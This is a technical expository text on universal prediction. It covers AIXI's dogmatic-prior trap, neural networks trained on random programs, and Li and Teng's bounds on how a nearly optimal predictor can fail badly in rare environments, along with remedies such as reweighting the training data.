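For agents that act, the choice of machine can do permanent damage. AIXI, the idealised agent introduced earlier, combines Solomonoff's mixture with planning for reward. Leike and Hutter show that a universal machine can make it follow almost any computable policy. Their construction, the *dogmatic prior*, works as follows:

1. Pick a computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and a small number $\varepsilon$.
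2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, it receives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Give this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight $\varepsilon/2$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the agent values a departure from $\pi$ at no more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, it follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if a different action would earn the maximum reward from then on.

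A predictor can't get stuck like this, because the next bit arrives whatever it forecasts, and a hypothesis that keeps favouring the wrong bit keeps losing weight. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if it always heeds a threat, it never finds out whether the threat is real. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what rewards other policies would have brought.

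The damage does not require a very large constant. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is ten bits for $\varepsilon=1/1024$. That difference adds about ten bits to a mixture predictor's total log loss over all time, but it can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have had.

One of their examples makes prediction a task for an agent, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. The trap disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because threats about later turns then don't affect its choices. The same is true of forecasters in Soares's problem, since no forecast affects a later bit.

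The same methods show that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends on the machine much more than the mixture's score does. Leike and Hutter show that for any version of AIXI, there is a universal mixture under which it scores at most $\varepsilon$ while the best policies score at least $1-\varepsilon$. They put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes an agent forever if it takes AIXI's first action and rewards it forever if it takes any other. Under another mixture, a policy of doing nothing scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

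Extra exploration can reduce the harm. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average reward approaches the best attainable from its own situation under any universal machine. Because the standard depends on the agent's own situation, an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where every action gives equally low reward. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

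## Neural networks trained on the score, and what a nearly best score guarantees

The mixture predictor is uncomputable, but a program can search for predictors that score almost as well. With a horizon, the total score is an average over environments drawn at random according to their weights, so anyone who can draw environments can estimate it from a sample. A neural network is a predictor with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the network's average log loss on the sample, which raises its estimated total score.

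Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks in this way. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a program at random by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine.
2. Run it for at most $s$ steps and cut its output at horizon $n$.
3. Have the network forecast each symbol of the output from the symbols before it.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the log loss.

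A program of $L$ bits is drawn with probability $2^{-L}$, so sampling gives each program its weight. The limits are necessary because a program may run forever or write without end. If the output ends before the horizon, the log loss stops at its last symbol, as in equation (1). No predictor has a higher total than the normalised mixture predictor for these limited programs, so that predictor is the ideal result. As the limits and the sample grow, its forecasts approach those of Solomonoff induction. A real network achieves this only if it can represent the mixture and training finds it, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

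### Random programs in seven instructions

Their universal machine, BrainPhoque, is a programming language with seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a working tape, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two form a loop, and one writes the current number to the output. In the experiment, the tape had 200 cells, each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, and the output had at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The programs took no input, so each wrote one fixed string, as Soares's machines do.

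Only about one in 5,000 random programs produced irregular output. The team found that drawing each instruction with probabilities that depend on the previous two could raise the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%. They proved that this change keeps the mixture universal, independently of Sterkenburg's similar theorem on biased coins. But the change alters the weights, and therefore the total score that the network learns to maximise. The reported results come from networks trained without it.

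The team compared five architectures: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added stack, recurrent networks with an added tape, and Transformers. A plain recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, and an LSTM controls that memory better. A Transformer looks back at all the symbols in a fixed window. The team trained each architecture in three sizes, with three random starting points per size. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, so each network was trained on at most 64 million different sequences.

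The experiments also used two kinds of data besides random programs. The first came from *variable-order Markov sources*, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm computes the exact mixture predictor for these sources. The second came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. Each test used 6,000 sequences.

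| Data | Comparison | Result at 256 symbols | Result at 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-order Markov sources | exact mixture predictor | large Transformer and large LSTM match it | LSTMs do best, Transformers fail |
| 15 algorithmic tasks | other networks | large Transformer wins clearly | Transformers fail |
| Random programs | loose upper limit on the mixture's loss | every network beats the limit, and larger ones lose less | LSTMs do best, Transformers fail |

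The networks had trained only on sequences of 256 symbols. Beyond that length, the Transformers' performance fell quickly and was often ten times worse than that of the other networks. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of the group's work, think the likely cause is the way Transformers encode positions, since training included no positions after 256. Context Tree Weighting does not have this problem. The training score does not constrain performance on longer sequences, because a score with a finite horizon $n$ excludes forecasts after turn $n$.

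Training on random programs also helped somewhat on other data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs gained most on the Markov sources.

The review also reports how close trained networks came to an exact mixture in one experiment, where they predicted tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unknown moments. Over 256 tosses, their cumulative regret differed from the exact predictor's by about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. The parameters stay fixed during a test, so a network has to adapt through what it remembers of the sequence. Mikulik and colleagues, whose work the review describes, found that LSTMs trained on ordinary coin tosses had internal states that corresponded to the running counts of heads and tails.

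### Human text in place of random programs

Genewein and colleagues regard training large language models as the same procedure, with human text in place of random programs. They cite a test in which Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, to compress other data. It reduced image patches to 48% of their size, against 61.7% for PNG, and speech to 21%, against 30.3% for FLAC. Since log loss amounts to compressed length, Chinchilla predicted these data better than the formats designed for them.

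However, the comparison leaves out the size of the model. Decompressing the files requires the model's parameters, which take up far more space than the gigabyte of test data. Equation (2) also leaves out the length of a predictor's own program.

There is also evidence that language models aren't exact mixture predictors. Falck and colleagues found that leading models systematically violate a condition that every such predictor meets on data whose order doesn't matter. Genewein and colleagues answer that the theory describes only a network trained to the optimum.

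*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that varied training data can't replace the choice of weights either. If every possible series of tasks is equally likely, each possible task is equally likely to come next, whatever the earlier ones were. A learner can therefore use past tasks to predict later ones only if it already considers some series more likely than others.

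### What a test on random programs measures

A predictor that knew the random program generating a sequence would have zero log loss, so a network's regret equals its log loss. The average log loss over the test sequences estimates the negative of the network's total score for the limited programs. The estimate leaves out every turn after the horizon and all programs that need more than 1,000 steps or 200 cells before they write.

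A nearly best score also guarantees little about rare environments. A particular sequence of eleven instructions has probability $7^{-11}$, so it has only about a 3% chance of appearing at least once among 64 million training programs. An environment of weight $2^{-20}$ should appear about 61 times in training, but has only a 0.6% chance of appearing among 6,000 test sequences.

The test also doesn't measure the network's shortfall, because nobody knows the mixture predictor's loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on that loss by removing useless instructions from each program. A program with $k$ instructions left has probability $7^{-k}$, so the mixture loses at most $k\log_2 7$ bits on that program's output, or about 56 bits for 20 instructions. Beating this limit is an achievement, because the limit is calculated from the program, which the network never sees. But many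 programs can write the same string, so the mixture may lose much less than the limit. Putting an upper limit on the network's shortfall would require a lower limit on the mixture's loss.

There are also reasons to expect a gap. A network that simulated every program step by step would need about as many layers as the programs have steps, unless it could reuse parts of the calculation. The largest Transformer had six layers, but the programs ran for up to 1,000 steps.

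### A small shortfall means a small average error

How much does a small shortfall matter? Genewein and colleagues split a network's expected loss into the source's entropy, the mixture's regret against the source, and the gap between the mixture and the network. For a source $\mu$ and a network $\rho$, the exact identity is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=H(\mu)+D(\mu\,\|\,\xi)+\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right].$$

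They write the last term as $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$, the shortfall. That is correct on average when the weights determine how often each source occurs, but for a particular source the term can be negative or far larger than the shortfall.

Li and Teng calculated how much larger, in a preprint of October 2026. They disclose that AI tools helped them develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. Their main measure is the squared difference between the environment's probability for a symbol and the predictor's, added up over both symbols and all turns. If the shortfall is at most $\eta$ bits, their average-case theorem states that

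$$\text{average squared error of }\rho-\text{average squared error of }\xi\;\le\;(\ln 2)\,\eta .$$

The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to the point. After any history, the mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the environments' forecasts. The variance is therefore the mixture's error, and the other predictor's excess error is the squared distance between its forecast and the mixture's. That squared distance, weighted by probability and summed over all histories, is at most $\ln 2$ times the shortfall.

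The four environments worked out by hand can be used to check this limit. The coin guesser's shortfall of 2.25 bits limits its excess error to 1.56, and its actual excess is 1.22. For Laplace's rule, the limit is 0.84 and the actual excess is 0.56. (These errors are twice the squared errors given earlier because they count both symbols.) For any predictor with a shortfall of 0.01 bits, the excess is at most 0.007.

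For a trained network, the theorem is useful only at a fixed horizon, since the shortfall of every computable predictor grows without limit.

The same kind of guarantee holds for log loss but fails for the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Li and Teng give an example with two environments, one producing endless ones with weight 3/4 and the other endless zeros with weight 1/4. The predictor that minimises the average squared Hellinger distance gives a probability of 9/10 that the first symbol is a 1, whereas the mixture gives 3/4.

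### A large error in one rare environment

In a single environment of weight $w$, a nearly best predictor can do very badly. The mixture's squared error there is at most $(\ln 2)\log_2(1/w)$. For a predictor with a shortfall of at most $\eta$ bits, Li and Teng prove the limit

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2\tfrac1w}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{w}}\right)^2 .$$

The term $\eta/w$ takes over when the environment is rare. With $\eta=0.01$ and $w=2^{-20}$, it is $0.01\times 1{,}048{,}576$, or about 10,500.

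| Weight of the environment | Limit for the exact mixture | $\eta/w$ with $\eta=0.01$ | Limit for a predictor within 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-5}$ | 3.5 | 0.32 | 5.4 |
| $2^{-10}$ | 6.9 | 10.2 | 28 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 | 10,486 | 7,900 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 20.8 | 10.7 million | 7.5 million |

A predictor can come close to these upper limits, as the *rare-prefix construction* shows. Suppose an environment writes an endless string $z$, and the mixture gives a small probability $q$ to some prefix $y$ of $z$. The constructed predictor copies the mixture, except that after seeing $y$ it forecasts 1/2 on each of the next $N$ turns, as long as the bits keep following $z$.

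- **Cost to the total.** The mixture gives each altered history a probability of at most $q$, and replacing a forecast with 1/2 adds at most one bit of divergence. The shortfall is therefore at most $qN$ bits.
- **Damage in the environment.** When $z$ is the true string, the predictor meets every one of the altered histories. Each adds 1/2 to its squared error and costs it a full bit of log loss.

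A shortfall of $\eta$ thus allows $N=\lfloor\eta/q\rfloor$ bad turns. If $q$ is barely above $2^{-20}$, a shortfall of 0.01 bits allows almost 10,500 of them. The squared error then totals about 5,200, and the predictor's log loss is almost 10,500 bits in an environment where the exact mixture's is at most 20.

The construction needs an opening with about as little probability under the mixture as the whole environment. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments have one. Their examples consist of $m$ ones, a zero, $m$ bits that have no short description, and then zeros forever. After those $m$ bits, a full description of the environment needs only a short further instruction, so the opening's probability is at most a constant times the environment's weight. The constant depends on the universal machine and could be large, which would reduce the number of bad turns in proportion.

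### Why the higher total can belong to the worse predictor

This affects how to interpret a difference between two predictors' totals. Let P be a predictor from the rare-prefix construction, with a shortfall of 0.01 bits. Let Q be the earlier copy of the mixture predictor that opens with 1/2 where the mixture opens with 3/4. Q's shortfall is 0.189 bits, so P's total is about 0.18 bits higher.

Yet Q loses at most 0.585 bits more than the mixture in any environment, while P loses thousands of bits more in one. Q is the better choice for anyone who cares about that environment. The score ranks P higher because it multiplies P's extra loss there by a weight of about one in a million.

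Experiments at short horizons can miss such a failure. At a horizon of 256 bits, a predictor that forecasts 1/2 for every bit after an opening of probability $2^{-20}$ has a shortfall of at most 0.00024 bits. The difference in the coin-tossing experiment was only 0.014 bits, but that is large enough to include about 59 failures of this size. The experiment doesn't show that the networks had any such failures, but a close match on average can't rule them out.

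Li and Teng point to a similar pattern in *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Earlier studies found that distillation can improve average performance while making it worse for under-represented groups. In Li and Teng's model, the mixture is the teacher and the trained predictor is the student.

### Protecting rare environments

One remedy is to sample the important rare environments more often. If they make up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the limit on their error depends on $\eta/\lambda$ instead of $\eta/w$. Giving 1% of the data to a single environment of weight $2^{-20}$ lowers its limit from about 7,900 to 8.9, provided training still comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture. The limit on the average excess error across all the original environments rises only from 0.007 to 0.034. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning a network on a new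 task while replaying some of its old data.

This remedy in effect changes the weights in equation (2), and somebody has to know in advance which rare environments matter. If the training data have category labels, another option is to minimise the excess log loss in the worst category, and the network doesn't need the labels after training.

A third proposal needs no labels. It raises the log loss of each whole sequence to a power $p$ of at least 2 before averaging, so that large losses count for more. For a predictor within $\eta$ of the best value of this new objective, the squared error in an environment of weight $w$ is at most of the order of

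$$\log\frac1w+\log(n+1)+\left(\frac{\eta}{w}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ and $\eta/w$ about 10,500, the last term is about 102. The figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because $\eta$ now measures a gap in squared bits.

The mixture is no longer the best predictor under this objective. If two strings have weights 3/4 and 1/4, the best probabilities under squared loss are about 0.61 and 0.39. They reduce the loss on the rarer string but lower the total score by 0.06 bits.

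### Training on a finite sample

So far we have taken the shortfall $\eta$ as given. In practice, training uses only a finite sample, and Li and Teng show that the expected shortfall can then be infinite, no matter how large the sample is.

In one example, the horizon is one turn and the only bit is a fair coin toss. Training selects one of two predictors. The first gives probability 1 to the outcome 0, and the second gives probability 1/4 to the outcome 1. If all $m$ training tosses are 0, which happens with probability $2^{-m}$, training selects the first predictor because it has a perfect score on the sample. Its shortfall is infinite because it gives no probability to a 1, which is possible. Otherwise, training selects the second predictor, whose shortfall is 0.21 bits. With 20 tosses, the chance of selecting the first predictor is less than one in a million, but any positive chance of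 an infinite shortfall makes the expected shortfall infinite.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Two errors remain even with unlimited data: the shortfall of the best predictor the network can represent, and the amount by which the trained network's loss on the sample exceeds the lowest it could reach. The chance that the trained network's shortfall exceeds the sum of these errors by any fixed amount falls exponentially as the sample grows.

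That fall can be extremely slow, however. The proof's exponent contains the square of the probability of the least likely possible string. If all $2^{256}$ strings of 256 bits are possible, that probability is at most $2^{-256}$, so the proof guarantees nothing until the sample contains more than $2^{512}$ sequences. Networks may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Squared error can't exceed 2 on any turn, so its average can't be infinite. Its expected average excess is at most the sum of the two remaining errors plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, though the rate may again be very slow.

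Log loss needs a different safeguard, such as mixing the trained predictor with the coin guesser and giving the coin guesser an initial weight of 1/1024. By the regret bound for mixtures, the combination loses at most 0.0014 bits more than the trained predictor on any string, and at most ten bits more than the coin guesser. Its shortfall at any fixed horizon is therefore finite. Mixing doesn't prevent the failures in the rare-prefix construction, where the predictor already forecasts 1/2 on every bad turn.
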